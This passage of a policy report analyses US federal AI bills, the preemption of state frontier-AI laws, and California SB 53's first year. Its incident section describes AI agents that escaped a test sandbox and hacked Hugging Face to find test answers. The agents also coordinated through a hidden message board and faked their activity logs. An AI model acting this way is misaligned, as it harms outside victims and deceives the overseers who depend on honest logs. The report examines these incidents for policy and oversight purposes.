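None of these proposals was close to becoming law in early December 2026. In August, Representative Suhas Subramanyam, a Virginia Democrat, was pushing for a September committee session on the FRONTIER Act and for new language on containing models during tests (Kelley, 2026, *Dem lawmaker hopes to add AI containment language to FRONTIER Act*). On 16 September, Trahan and Beyer led a bipartisan appeal to House leaders to act immediately (Office of Rep. Lori Trahan, 2026, *Trahan, Beyer Lead Bipartisan Push for House Leaders to Act Immediately*). A day later,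 *11 AI Bills Cleared Committee this Summer* (Saxena, 2026) reported that none of the 11 had reached the House floor.

All pending bills will lapse when this Congress ends on 3 January 2027, including H.R. 9925 and the Hawley-Blumenthal bill. Their sponsors would have to reintroduce them and start over in committee. This matters little for Trahan's revised bill and the SAFE AI Act, since both were still being drafted.

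The new Congress will be more favourable to strict rules. Democrats won majorities in both chambers in November, so they will choose the committee chairs and decide which bills reach a vote. Cantwell would normally be in line to lead the Senate Commerce Committee, and Trahan already sits on the House committee that handles technology. Trahan writes that the July bill's requirements once felt like the best Democrats could hope for under Republican control, but she now calls them "table stakes". So Democrats are likely to start from her November version or something stronger.

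But Trump will be president until January 2029, and he still opposed federal AI legislation when he announced the Accord. Overriding a veto takes two-thirds of each chamber, or 290 votes in the House and 67 in the Senate if everyone votes, so Democrats would need many Republicans. Obernolte, Franklin, Maloy and Hawley have all sponsored or cosponsored bills with mandatory duties, which suggests that some Republican votes are available. Each change towards the November version could lose some of those votes, particularly adding the power to pause a model without an emergency. The July bill might therefore have a better chance of becoming law than the stronger version its cosponsor now prefers.

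## Can federal action displace the state laws?

Article VI of the US Constitution makes the Constitution, federal statutes and treaties the supreme law, so a state law that conflicts with a valid federal statute has no effect. Lawyers call this preemption. Congress can specify in a statute which kinds of state law the statute displaces. If it doesn't, a court may still find a conflict, for instance because a company cannot obey both laws or because the state law would defeat the federal law's purpose.

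Federal and state laws on the same subject don't necessarily conflict. Suppose Congress required developers to report incidents to the Commerce Department within 72 hours, without mentioning state law. A company could file that report and send another to California within 15 days, so both duties would probably stand.

Article VI does not list executive orders among the kinds of federal law that override state law. A president can use an executive order to direct federal agencies, but it displaces a state statute only if it rests on a power the Constitution or Congress has given the president. Agency regulations can also preempt state law, but only within powers Congress has granted. No act of Congress gives the president or any agency clear authority to set aside state laws on frontier AI, so Trump has needed Congress or the courts to do it.

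### From the moratorium to the December 2025 order

Republicans first tried to displace the state laws through Congress. In May 2025 the House passed a budget bill that would have stopped states from enforcing most AI laws for ten years. The moratorium covered laws that "limit", "restrict" or "regulate" AI models, AI systems or automated decisions, according to the FPF comparison of federal proposals. It set no federal safety rules in their place. Negotiators tried a five-year version, but the compromise collapsed, and on 1 July the Senate voted 99 to 1 to remove the moratorium from the bill.

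The moratorium would probably have blocked SB 53, but it was voted down, and Wiener expanded the bill about a week later. The Carnegie Endowment (2025) observed that month that the new state bills emphasised transparency partly because of the controversy over SB 1047, and had dropped that bill's liability provisions. Late in the year, Republican leaders again sought preemption, this time by trying to attach it to the annual defence bill, but failed.

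Trump then signed an executive order, *Ensuring a National Policy Framework for Artificial Intelligence*, on 11 December 2025. It gave the attorney general 30 days to create a task force solely to challenge state AI laws in court, and the Commerce Department 90 days, until 11 March 2026, to identify "onerous" state laws. These were to include any that might compel developers to disclose information in violation of the First Amendment, wording that could be used against a disclosure law like SB 53.

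The order also used federal funding to put pressure on states. States with laws on Commerce's list were to lose access to whatever remained of their share of a $42 billion broadband programme after they had paid for building networks. Other agencies were to consider restricting discretionary grants to states that did not enact such laws, or that agreed not to enforce them while receiving the money. These conditions are legally doubtful because Congress controls federal spending, and a department generally cannot add conditions that Congress did not authorise. A state could also refuse the conditions and keep its AI law, losing only the grant.

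The Federal Communications Commission was to consider a national reporting and disclosure standard that would preempt state standards and apparently replace SB 53. But Congress gave the commission power over communications such as telephone, radio and cable, and it is hard to see how training an AI model falls under any of them.

Finally, the order directed Trump's advisers to recommend a federal statute that would replace conflicting state laws, except those on child safety, data centre infrastructure and the states' own use of AI. This was in effect an admission that the order could not displace state laws by itself. A statute is the surest way to do so, but Trump still opposed federal AI legislation when he announced the Accord in September 2026.

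### What the task force has done

Attorney General Pam Bondi set up the task force in January 2026. The Justice Department's best-known case so far challenges Colorado's law on algorithmic discrimination, which the December order had criticised. In April the department joined xAI's suit against the law, arguing that it violated the constitutional guarantee of equal protection. Colorado has since replaced the law with one that Bullock describes as less onerous and more friendly to business. Federal pressure may have contributed to the change, but Colorado's legislators had already postponed the original law before Trump signed his order.

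The argument against Colorado would be of little use against the frontier laws, which don't deal with discrimination. The Justice Department does not appear to have sued over SB 53, the RAISE Act or SB 315 by early December 2026. By then, SB 53 had been in force for eleven months and New York had opened its register of developers. The threat to funding did not deter Illinois either. Its House passed SB 315 five months after the order, with no votes against.

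Suing would be awkward for the administration, which has asked six leading developers to hire outside auditors under the Accord. That request makes it harder to argue that Illinois's audit requirement is an intolerable burden. Anthropic supported SB 53 and OpenAI has asked California to strengthen it, so a suit against that law would try to free companies from rules that two of the largest accept. The administration could still sue, and so could a smaller developer.

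### May one state regulate a national industry?

The December order told the task force to argue, among other things, that state AI laws unconstitutionally regulate interstate commerce. The Constitution gives Congress the power to regulate trade between the states. Courts have long inferred from this a rule, called the dormant Commerce Clause, that states may not discriminate against that trade or burden it excessively, even where Congress has passed no law.

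The argument is that a developer that trains a model in Texas and sells access to it nationwide cannot sensibly write one safety framework for Californians and another for everyone else, because the same model serves them all. California's rules therefore govern how the company manages risk everywhere, although people in the other 49 states had no vote on them. If many states passed such rules, the rules might eventually conflict, and the strictest legislature would in practice set national policy.

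The Supreme Court's decision in *National Pork Producers Council v. Ross* (2023) is probably the best guide to this question. California bans the sale of pork from the offspring of sows kept in very small pens, wherever the farm is. Nearly all the pork that Californians eat comes from other states, so the law mostly affects farmers elsewhere. The court upheld the dismissal of the pork industry's challenge and rejected the idea that a state law is almost automatically invalid because its practical effects fall outside the state.

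SB 53 looks easier to defend than the pork law. It treats developers alike wherever they are based, and several of the largest, including OpenAI, Anthropic and Google, have their headquarters in California, so the state is mainly burdening its own companies. Under an older test, a court can still strike down an even-handed law if its burden on interstate trade clearly exceeds its local benefits. But SB 53 mostly requires paperwork and is meant to prevent catastrophic harm.

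The justices in the pork case split five to four on the result and disagreed about how courts should weigh burdens against benefits, so a challenger with good evidence of cost might do better. A challenge would also be stronger if two states made incompatible demands, such as if one required developers to publish test results that another required them to keep secret. At present a company can use much the same documents in all three states. New York may have the most trouble enforcing its law, since Bullock suggests that constitutional and practical limits could stop its financial regulator from supervising Californian software companies as closely as the Commerce Department could.

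The First Amendment may be a greater threat to these laws. In 2024 a federal appeals court blocked part of a California law that made social media companies report how they defined and handled categories such as hate speech, because the requirement compelled them to speak on controversial subjects. A developer could argue that requiring a framework likewise forces it to give opinions about speculative dangers. California would answer that it is asking for facts about the safety of a commercial product, which governments have much more freedom to require. That answer seems right for security practices and test results, but less certain for a company's judgement of how likely a catastrophe is.

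### How the bills would treat state law

Congress could make most of these arguments unnecessary with a clear preemption clause. Recent proposals differ greatly in how much state law they would displace.

| Proposal | State rules displaced | Duration |
|---|---|---|
| Moratorium, 2025 | most laws regulating AI models, AI systems or automated decisions | ten years, then five in a compromise |
| Great American AI Act, draft of June 2026 | laws "specifically regulating" the development of AI models | three years |
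| FRONTIER Act, July 2026 | "new substantive obligations" on developers concerning transparency about catastrophic risk, outside audits and incident reports | no end date |
| Senate negotiators' draft, September 2026 | state AI laws, on terms not yet published | not published |
| Trahan's revision, November 2026 | stronger state laws remain | not applicable |
| SAFE AI Act, outline of November 2026 | stronger state laws remain | not applicable |

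The Great American AI Act defined development as everything a developer does to a model before deployment, including setting training objectives, fine-tuning, and deciding whether the model is safe enough to release. It exempted laws of general application and laws on "post-deployment activities" from preemption. Some commentators thought the act would preempt only the three frontier laws. Bullock disagrees, because a court would probably look at what a state law does as well as what it is called. A law written for companies that offer chatbots might be preempted if those companies could comply only by retraining the model.

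He relies partly on another case about pigs, *National Meat Association v. Harris* (2012). A federal statute barred states from adding their own rules on how slaughterhouses operate, and California had banned the sale of meat from animals that could not walk. The Supreme Court struck down the ban as applied to federally inspected pig slaughterhouses, reasoning that states could otherwise impose any rule on a slaughterhouse by framing it as a ban on sales. California lost because Congress had passed a preemption clause, which was absent from the case it won in 2023. The wording of a preemption clause in an AI bill therefore matters far more to the states than the December order does.

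Bullock thinks the draft would almost certainly have displaced parts of California's privacy regulations and a Texas ban on developing AI systems intended to produce child sexual abuse material. It might also have displaced child safety laws for chatbots, such as Idaho's. It would also have blocked new state laws until the three years were up, which he considers the more serious loss.

### What the FRONTIER Act's clause would leave

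The FRONTIER Act's sponsors responded by limiting preemption to the three kinds of duty that their bill imposes on developers. The House text expressly preserves laws of general application, laws on how businesses and individuals use AI, laws protecting minors, and states' rules for their own purchases. The *Section-by-Section Summary* from Rep. Trahan's office lists SB 53, the RAISE Act and SB 315 as examples of the statutes the preemption clause targets.

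But the clause bars states from adopting or enforcing laws that impose "new" obligations, and the bill doesn't define "new". It could mean obligations created after the bill becomes law, which would leave SB 53 in place and bar only later additions. It could also mean obligations that go beyond the federal ones, in which case California might still enforce the parts of SB 53 that match federal law. The sponsors' summary and the word "enforce" both suggest that the bill would displace existing state laws, but the summary is not part of the statute, and a company and a state could easily spend years in court over what "new" means.

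If the bill does displace the existing state laws, it might do so before the federal duties take effect. The federal duties to publish a framework and hire an auditor would start at least a year after enactment, while the preemption clause has no delayed start. Had the bill become law on 1 March 2027, California could have lost the power to enforce its framework duty that day, and developers would have had no federal one until at least 1 March 2028. Congress could avoid this gap by ending each state duty only when its federal replacement begins.

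The clause also covers developers who would have no federal duties, because it protects anyone who builds an AI model, however small, from new state duties in the three areas. For example, California requires a company to publish a framework if it has annual revenue of $600 million, has trained a frontier model and has spent $750 million on AI over three years. Under the bill, that company would have no federal framework duty because it falls below the $1 billion spending test, and California could no longer impose one. States also could not require safety reports on specialised biological models, which the 2023 order covered at a lower threshold and the bill leaves out.

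In other ways the clause is narrow, covering disclosure, audits and reporting but not every rule on developers' conduct. New York could not keep its register, because the clause treats compulsory registration as part of auditing. The state might still be able to require a shutdown mechanism, as Hochul has suggested, or even prohibit the release of a model that poses an unreasonable risk, as the original RAISE Act would have done. A court could find that such a law obstructs the federal scheme, since the bill doesn't rule out implied preemption. Still, it would be odd for Congress to stop a state from requiring a safety report while perhaps letting it ban the model.

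State whistleblower protections would probably survive too, since they restrict how a company treats its staff and don't require it to disclose anything. Their survival matters because the bill has no such protections. ARI's *FRONTIER Act Improves on Prior Proposal, but Requires Critical Changes* criticises both this omission and the preemption. SB 53's ban on misleading statements about catastrophic risk is less likely to survive, because a court might regard it as a disclosure rule. Prosecutors would then have to rely on general consumer protection law or the bill's weaker provisions.

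Republican senators John Thune and Ted Cruz were negotiating with Democratic senator Amy Klobuchar over a bill that would override state AI laws, according to a Reuters report relayed in *Senate AI bill would let Washington block unsafe models* (Stan, 2026). In return, developers would have to design their products to prevent catastrophic risks, and the government could block the release of certain unsafe models, subject to challenge in court. That would give the public more protection than any state law does now. But without the bill's text, nobody can tell whether it would displace three disclosure laws or several hundred others.

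Trahan's November revision and the SAFE AI Act avoid most of these problems by letting states go further than federal law. Courts would still have to decide what counts as going further if, for example, the federal law had a shorter deadline for incident reports but a state law covered more types of incident. The safest wording would let a state enforce any duty that a company can obey while also obeying the federal one.

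### When a state accepts a federal standard

The states have also chosen to accommodate federal rules to some extent. California's Office of Emergency Services can designate a federal law, regulation or guidance document as an alternative to the state's incident-reporting rules. The alternative must have reporting standards substantially equivalent to or stricter than California's, and it must be intended to assess, detect or mitigate catastrophic risk. It does not have to require any report to California.

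A developer that wants to use the alternative declares this to the office. It then complies with California's incident-reporting rules by meeting the federal standard, and breaks California law if it doesn't meet that standard. The office must withdraw the designation if the federal standard stops qualifying. New York has a similar clause, but developers must send the state a copy of whatever they file with federal officials. Neither clause excuses a company from publishing its framework or transparency reports. Illinois would accept a federal standard in place of its whole Act if the standard also requires independent audits.

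Nothing the federal government has now seems to qualify:

- Executive Order 14409 offers testing before release, and its framework as publicly described has no duty to report incidents. State officials would also find it difficult to designate an unpublished document.
- The Accord is a set of promises by companies, so it is hardly a law, regulation or guidance document, and it sends progress reports to company boards.
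- CAISI's agreements give government staff access to models, but they are contracts with particular developers.
- Securities rules make listed companies disclose serious cyberattacks, usually within four business days of finding them material. They protect investors, however, and don't cover a model that deceives its developer.

A qualifying standard would not need an act of Congress, because California accepts guidance documents. CAISI could publish a voluntary standard with the same four kinds of incident and a 15-day deadline. If California designated it, state law would bind any developer that chose to follow it. The administration could reduce duplicate reporting this way with little effort. But it would also have to accept California's view of what developers should report, which may be why it has shown more interest in removing state laws than in matching them.

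The FRONTIER Act's incident rules would easily qualify under the equivalence clauses, since they set a 72-hour deadline and cover thefts that injure nobody. But if the bill passed with its July preemption clause, it would probably displace the state duties, and the equivalence clauses would then have no effect.

### One national rule or a federal minimum?

Supporters of a single rule say companies need to know what the law requires without having to learn it state by state. Obernolte promises developers "clear rules of the road", according to Ripon Advance. Representative Scott Peters, a California Democrat, backed the FRONTIER Act for offering uniform standards "instead of a fifty-state patchwork", in a statement carried by Capitol Releases. OpenAI's June 2026 blueprint would create uniformity through a federal law that codifies recent and pending state laws, according to *MARKUP Democratic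 Governance of Frontier AI* (Khan, 2026).

The three frontier laws are too similar for complaints about a patchwork of state rules to be very persuasive yet. A stronger reason for federal action is expertise. Bullock argues that if advanced AI becomes a grave national security problem, only the federal government will have the money, staff and constitutional authority to manage it, and that the government cannot build a capable regulator in a few months. He cites xAI, which complies with SB 53 by publishing a brief, general framework. California has no realistic way to demand the detail that xAI's competitors provide, whereas the Commerce Department could set minimum standards by regulation.

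That is a reason to pass a federal law, but it doesn't by itself require Congress to remove the state ones. Commerce could set its minimum standards while California kept SB 53. Bullock accepts preemption only if Congress replaces state rules on transparency, audits and incident reports one for one with robust federal versions, which he calls a reasonable compromise.

Those who prefer a federal minimum standard worry most that a preemptive law might fix the rules of 2026 in place while the models went on improving, because Congress has found it much harder than the states to pass AI laws. Federal duties also depend on the officials who enforce them, and Commerce Secretary Lutnick has generally been sceptical of AI safety concerns. If Commerce neglected its duties under a minimum standard, the states could still enforce their own laws. Under the July bill, state attorneys general who opted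 in could sue over breaches of the federal duties on frameworks, reporting, audits and outside verification, but the states could not strengthen those duties.

ARI would allow preemption on strict conditions. Congress would first have to pass mandatory standards set by the government, with independent checks and a fair procedure for restricting dangerous models. Even then, ARI argues, federal law should displace state law only on the function it has taken over, and courts should resolve any doubt in the states' favour. ARI also holds that obeying the federal rules should not protect a company from being sued under other state laws. In its September coalition letter, ARI took a firmer position, asking that states remain free to go beyond the federal rules.

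Experience so far favours a federal minimum. CSIS describes the states as "laboratories of democracy", and the description fits this case. The FRONTIER Act takes many of its duties from the three state laws, which would not have been available to copy if the Senate had kept the moratorium in July 2025. Some of the bill's improvements, such as reporting stolen weights before anyone is hurt, address faults that became obvious only after states had passed laws.

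A bill that leaves the states free would be politically difficult to pass. Obernolte had supported the moratorium and, according to Bullock, spent months looking for a Democrat who would accept preemption before Trahan agreed. Obernolte accepted audits and federal oversight in exchange for preemption. A bill without it takes away what he gained, so its sponsors will need Republicans who value state power for its own sake, such as Maloy, who defends Utah's right to set its own safeguards.

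## Have the state laws filled the federal gap?

Only California's law, SB 53, has a record to judge. By December 2026 it had been in force for eleven months, while New York's law and the first parts of Illinois's start in January 2027. SB 53 has given the public more information about how developers manage catastrophic risk, but it has done much less to replace the information that federal officials were meant to receive under the 2023 order.

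### The first year of SB 53

By the summer of 2026, Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind, Meta and xAI had all published or updated fuller safety frameworks, according to the Future of Life Institute's *AI Safety Index Summer 2026* (2026). The institute, a nonprofit that campaigns on the risks of advanced AI, links these changes to approaching compliance deadlines in the United States and Europe. California's SB 53 therefore probably had some effect, although nobody can separate it from the effect of the European rules.

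The index also found that the frameworks have "weak teeth". Some lack numerical thresholds, genuinely independent audits or clear rules on who makes decisions. Without a numerical threshold, a company that promises to act when a model gives "significant" help with a weapon can decide what counts as significant after seeing the test results. SB 53 apparently allows all these omissions. Quality also varies a lot between companies. The index calls Anthropic's framework comparatively detailed and notes its commitment to third-party audits, whereas xAI's is the brief, general document that Bullock complained about.

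Anthropic published a framework specifically for SB 53 in December 2025 and kept it somewhat separate from its older Responsible Scaling Policy. If other developers do the same, they could put their firmest promises in a voluntary document and only promises that carry less legal risk in the document that the attorney general can enforce.

Stanford Law School's *California's "Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act" Gap Analysis* (2026) compared SB 53 with a set of principles for governing AI and found only partial or vague alignment. It concluded that the law "merely provides disclosure of intentions", whereas the principles call for demonstrated capabilities and verified compliance. That is a little harsh, because transparency reports must also summarise test results. The analysis appeared when the law had been in effect for only eleven days, so it assesses the text and not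 what companies did.

On 5 February 2026, OpenAI released GPT-5.3-Codex, a programming model that the company had rated "high" for cybersecurity risk under its framework, based on its own testing, according to a critical blog post by Controlplane Labs. By 10 February, within six weeks of SB 53 taking effect, a watchdog group had accused OpenAI of violating it, as Fortune (2026) reported. This was the first public accusation under the law. OpenAI said it had complied. The attorney general's office said it was committed to enforcing the state's laws but would neither confirm nor deny an investigation.

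This is some evidence that publication works. A private group with no power to demand documents could compare a company's promises with its conduct within days. Nobody outside government could have done that with a confidential report to Commerce. But OpenAI's defence rested partly on how to read a passage in the model's safety report, and a developer that writes its own rules will usually have a plausible reading that favours it.

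It is harder to tell whether companies have met their duties to report confidentially. Developers send their summaries of internal-use risk only to the Office of Emergency Services (OES). Rebecca Bauer-Kahan, who chairs the California Assembly's privacy committee, said at a hearing on 10 August that it was "unclear to date if anyone is actually complying" with SB 53. Her remark is fair about these summaries but goes too far about the frameworks, which anyone can read.

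Bauer-Kahan then asked Jonathan Snow, the OES official in charge of homeland security, whether the office had received any reports through its portal. Snow answered that it was working with OpenAI and Anthropic on their recent incidents and gave no number, according to the transcript in CalMatters' *Assembly Standing Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection* (2026). He also said OES "can receive" quarterly summaries, without saying it had received any. A company on the standard schedule should have sent two by then. The first official, anonymised account of incidents is due from January 2027.

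### The Hugging Face hack as a test

The incidents Snow mentioned are the best test so far of whether SB 53 gives officials the information they need. In the most serious one, OpenAI was measuring how well two advanced models could exploit software flaws, with their usual safeguards reduced or switched off. The models found a previously unknown flaw in the software that separated their test environment from the internet, and escaped through it. They inferred that Hugging Face might have the test answers, so they broke into its servers to look for them. *Frontier Artificial Intelligence and the Future of Cybersecurity* (2026), the California State Assembly's briefing paper for the hearing, reports that the models also got into accounts on several other online services.

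| Date in 2026 | What happened |
|---|---|
| May | OpenAI detects irregular activity by its agents |
| 9–13 July | OpenAI's models carry out about 17,600 hacking actions on the internet |
| 16 July | Hugging Face announces a breach |
| 21 July | OpenAI announces that its models were responsible |
| 30 July | Anthropic discloses three break-ins by its own models |
| 10 August | OES tells legislators that the OpenAI hack did not meet SB 53's threshold |
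| Late August | METR and Redwood Research, two AI research groups, publish an outside investigation |

Hugging Face detected the intrusion itself. Its announcement on 16 July, according to KQED, described an automated attacker of the kind the industry had expected. OpenAI identified the attacker five days later. Snow acknowledged that information about this and similar incidents came from voluntary public disclosure, not from any legal duty to report.

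John Lindsay of OpenAI told the hearing that three unusual conditions had combined. Agents in separate test runs had improvised a way to pass information to one another, one of the models was a highly persistent internal prototype, and the tests ran without the filters that protect OpenAI's released products. Mission Local reported that METR and Redwood found that about 1,200 agents had discovered the improvised message board and 700 had joined the attack. Some agents also faked parts of their activity logs.

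Did SB 53 require OpenAI to report this? Snow said that the hack "did not meet the threshold", and for three of the law's four kinds of critical safety incident he was clearly right. Nobody stole the weights, nobody was injured, and the damage was nowhere near $1 billion. The remaining kind, a model that deceives its developer to get around controls or monitoring, needs no injury. It has three elements:

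- Deception of the developer. The faked logs seem to satisfy this, and perhaps the hidden messages do too.
- No test designed to produce the deception. OpenAI was running a test, but of hacking. It had not set out to see whether the models would falsify records.
- A materially increased catastrophic risk. Models had just attacked a real company with no human directing them, which is one of the dangers in the statute's definition. OpenAI could answer that the damage was modest, that most skilled hackers could have used the same techniques, and that its released products have stronger safeguards.

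There was therefore a reasonable case for reporting, and Snow's answer was too confident. The Institute for Law & AI considers it "far from clear" whether the hack triggered the reporting duties in the three state laws. Snow spoke before METR and Redwood published their findings, but in a statement that Mission Local published in September, an OES spokesperson still said only that the law was never meant to cover every cyber incident at an AI developer. The briefing paper for legislators described reportable incidents as those causing death, injury or more than $1 billion in damage, and left out deception. If officials and legislators overlook this part of the law, developers have little reason to read it broadly.

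A report on the hack would have come too late to help anyway. If OpenAI discovered the attack on 13 July, New York's 72-hour deadline would have fallen on 16 July, the day of Hugging Face's own announcement, and California's 15-day deadline on 28 July, a week after OpenAI disclosed the attack publicly.

A report on the irregular activity in May could have made a difference, because the attack was still weeks away. Snow told legislators that OpenAI had noticed similar misbehaviour by its agents before the hack but had not fixed the problem in time. Officials who knew this could have asked whether the company should keep running hacking tests with its safeguards lowered. SB 53 does not require companies to report near misses, a duty that would probably have covered the May activity.

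The 2023 order would not have done much better. Even if Commerce had finalised its 2024 rule, OpenAI's next answers would probably not have been due until 21 August. Commerce might have learned of the trouble from the previous answers in May, but only if OpenAI had found it by then and thought that a question covered it.

### Other incidents and the investigation

After OpenAI's announcement, Anthropic searched about 141,000 of its test logs and found three cases in which its models had broken into real organisations. The models reached them without escaping, because an outside contractor had left the test environment connected to the internet. The instructions stated that the model was offline, and the targets' names resembled those of the fictional companies in the exercise.

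Kyla Guru of Anthropic told the hearing that one of the models involved was not a frontier model. SB 53 defines critical safety incidents in terms of frontier models, so a developer might not have to report a break-in by a smaller model, even if it injured someone. Guru suggested that the state and the companies examine whether the compute threshold is still right. That would be a better use of the Department of Technology's annual review of definitions than simply raising the threshold as models grow.

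Meta also disclosed an incident, and in September Reuters linked OpenAI's agents to the hijacking of a German website in May. Companies have not reported every incident under Europe's broader rules either. According to LawAI's *The EU AI Act Mandates AI Incident Reporting—If We’re Lucky*, OpenAI did not report a May 2026 incident involving RubyGems, a software distribution service, and has not said whether it reported a June breach of an Australian government health portal to the European AI Office. The commentary attributes this partly to legal uncertainty about what companies must report. Broader wording in California's law would help only if companies and officials agreed on what it meant.

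Mission Local reported on 9 September that Attorney General Rob Bonta had announced an investigation into the OpenAI hack, but mentioned no lawsuit or penalty. The investigation could be valuable because it can cover questions that METR and Redwood agreed to leave out. They worked with OpenAI's permission and agreed to examine only the 18 days from 26 June to 13 July, and not to assess how well OpenAI's safeguards had worked or how well the company had investigated and repaired the failure. The attorney general made no such agreement and can ask what the company knew in May. Members of Congress had also demanded records from OpenAI, with little success.

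If Bonta found that OpenAI had broken its own framework, he could seek up to $1 million per violation under SB 53. This may be the law's most useful role in the affair, because a developer that had no duty to report an incident can still be liable for the carelessness that led to it, if the developer had committed to taking more care in its framework.

### What makes incident reporting work

Older industries have had decades to learn how to collect accident reports. Wei and Heim (2025), in *Designing Incident Reporting Systems for Harms from General-Purpose AI*, reviewed reporting systems in nine American fields: nuclear power, aviation, pesticides, pharmaceuticals, cybersecurity, dams, rail, workplace safety and healthcare. They classified each system by features such as its purpose, who reports to whom, whether reporting is compulsory, and whether it covers near misses as well as harm.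 Because they chose industries with well-established systems, the study can't show how much reporting improved safety, but it is a good guide to what designers of such systems have found practical.

One finding is that a single reporting system rarely succeeds both at helping people learn from accidents and at punishing those responsible. An engineer who might be fined for a mistake will hesitate to describe it frankly. Wei and Heim suggest that governments with both aims may need a separate system for each.

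California combines incident reporting and enforcement in one system. A developer reports an incident to OES, which may share the report with the attorney general, who can sue. This is reasonable for serious incidents, since few companies would voluntarily report that their model had killed someone. For less serious incidents, it gives lawyers a reason to advise against reporting whenever it is unclear whether an incident meets the definition. The Federal Aviation Administration addresses this problem by running at least eight separate voluntary programmes for pilots, flight attendants, air traffic controllers, technicians and others.

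OES could set up a voluntary channel for near misses, and the companies' openness at the August hearing suggests that some would use it. SB 53 exempts reports of critical safety incidents from public records requests, but the exemption may not cover voluntary reports of lesser incidents. Journalists could then request those reports, so the legislature would probably have to extend the exemption first.

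Wei and Heim also stress coverage, meaning how many kinds of people can report. They cite an estimate that 91 per cent of collisions between wildlife and commercial aircraft are reported to the aviation agency. Most reports come through one central system, but at least ten others contribute. Air traffic staff supply 7 per cent of the reports in the database and add details to another 7 per cent that others had filed.

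SB 53 does fairly well here on paper, because any member of the public can report a critical safety incident. This matters because a victim may disclose a breach before the developer does, as Hugging Face did when it was hacked. But officials don't have to review reports from the public, and a victim can rarely tell from its own logs whether an attacker is a frontier model, a smaller model or a person using ordinary software. Reports from companies like Hugging Face would be most useful if officials could match them with reports from developers, but under the present definition there will often be no developer report.

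Volunteers already run public databases of AI incidents. Wei and Heim call these a good start but say they often lack the information needed to learn from an incident, and lack support from industry and government. Eight of the nine industries have some reporting system beyond independent databases. A state office with legal powers therefore improves on what existed when SB 53 passed, even if it has asked for too little so far.

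### Who reads the reports?

The governor's budget of early 2026 proposed two positions and $618,000 a year for OES to run the SB 53 reporting systems, according to the California Senate Budget and Fiscal Review Committee's *Subcommittee No. 5 Agenda* (2026). The budget also proposed the eight positions the state Department of Justice had expected to need, at $2.2 million in the first year, for a combined ten positions and about $2.8 million that year.

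| Body | Resources for frontier AI | Main job |
|---|---|---|
| California OES | two positions and $618,000 a year, as proposed | receives incident reports and internal-use summaries |
| California Department of Justice | eight positions and $2.2 million in the first year, as proposed | enforces SB 53 |
| New York's DIGIT | first full-time employee announced in September 2026; developers pay its costs | registers developers, receives reports, writes rules |
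| Illinois | auditors whom developers pay, from 2028 | checks compliance with frameworks |
| CAISI, federal | more than 40 model evaluations completed | tests models by agreement with developers |

Two people could handle the 32 summaries OES would receive each year if eight large developers each sent one every quarter. But they could not check whether the summaries were right, so OES would have to rely on what the developers told it. Even OpenAI, with full access to its own systems, needed outside specialists to help it go through billions of agent actions after the Hugging Face hack.

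California has somewhat more resources than the two positions suggest, because they belong to an office with more than 1,900 staff that oversees the state's cybersecurity centre and a network for assessing threats. After the summer's incidents, the centre briefed developers on what SB 53 requires and began writing procedures for responding to reports. It would have been better to have these procedures ready in January. According to the committee's agenda, late amendments gave OES work that the bill's original cost estimates had not included, which partly explains the delay.

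The state can also recruit people who know the subject. Michael Chen, a co-author of the Carnegie report by Ziosi and colleagues, now works at OES. The report's author list also shows that the state is competing with AI companies for such people. Cuéllar, who helped lead the governor's expert group, has since gone to Anthropic, and one of the report's advisers has gone to OpenAI.

New York may find it easier to expand its office, DIGIT, because the law makes large developers fund it, and a bigger office would cost them very little. Illinois has avoided the need for a larger office by making developers hire auditors. The auditors bring expertise the state lacks, but officials have to rely on their honesty and skill.

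The federal government's advantage comes as much from its staff's access to restricted information as from their number. CAISI's testers have worked with unreleased models, and intelligence agencies can compare a model's abilities with what foreign governments are trying to do. A state employee who reads in a summary that a model is moderately good at one kind of cyberattack may have no way of knowing that an enemy lacks exactly that ability.

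### Could a state do the federal job?

The order's reporting duties had several purposes, and a state could help with some of them much more than with others.

| Purpose | Does a state receive the information? | Could it assess it? | Could it pass it to federal agencies? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Warning of training runs | No | Only roughly | It has nothing to pass on |
| National-security testing | In summary | For cyberattacks, partly; for biological weapons, hardly | New York can share internal-use summaries; California restricts them |
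| Knowledge of computing clusters | No | It could confirm that a site exists, but not what runs there | It has nothing to pass on |
| Knowledge of foreign customers | No | No | It has nothing to pass on |
| Security of model weights | A public description, and reports of thefts that cause serious harm | Not without inspections | Yes, but it will seldom have a theft to report |

Officials want advance notice of training runs so that they can prepare tests and defences before a model exists. The public got an early warning about one model in 2026 because OpenAI chose to give it. In August, OpenAI said that Astra, which it had not yet released, had reached a safety threshold at which it might carry out sophisticated cyberattacks by itself, and that the company had paused some internal work until its security was stronger, according to Fortune (2026). A company that preferred to keep quiet could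 have told only the state about the same model, in a confidential summary, and even that would have depended on whether the company had assessed the risk from internal use.

Notice of a large training run would not help a state much by itself. A federal agency that received it could arrange for CAISI to test the model a few months later, while California has no testing body. The state could ask the company questions, but SB 53 gives it no power to make the company withhold the model.

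**National-security testing.** California is better placed to use test results about hacking than any other kind of result. Its cybersecurity centre already warns public bodies about software flaws, and Snow said that developers' risk assessments would help it identify patterns that attackers might exploit. The state has over 1,300 water districts, many of them small and poorly defended. If a developer found that its new model was good at breaking into industrial control systems, state officials could act on that information, perhaps faster than federal officials.

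But the information has to be specific. Guru told legislators that developers need tests built on realistic copies of California's critical networks, and asked the state to support organisations that could build them. A water district can't learn which equipment to protect from a summary that rates a model's cyber abilities as high or moderate. For biological weapons, the state has neither the classified knowledge nor the laboratories to judge a worrying result, so its best option would be to call the federal government.

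SB 53 restricts access to the summaries of internal-use risk that developers send to California's Office of Emergency Services (OES), so OES may not be free to share them with the federal government. These summaries are the documents most likely to contain a dangerous test result before a model is released. If California's legislature changes only one thing about them, it should let OES send them to a federal agency that can protect them.

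**Clusters and foreign customers.** A state knows about large data centres through construction permits and electricity connections, but it doesn't know who is renting the machines or what they are training. Cluster and cloud reports were meant to help answer those questions. Snow's office is in contact with the FBI, the Department of Homeland Security and the federal cybersecurity agency, so it would know whom to call if it found something suspicious, but no state law makes it likely to do so.

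Developers sometimes detect foreign misuse themselves. In September 2025 Anthropic investigated a Chinese state-sponsored group that had used its model to do 80 to 90 per cent of the work in an espionage campaign against about 30 organisations. Anthropic shut the group out, told the victims and the authorities, and published its findings, which were more useful than a customer's name and address would have been. But the group was using a finished model. If a foreign company rented American chips to train its own model, no separate developer would be watching, only a cloud provider, which has no duty to tell a US state government.

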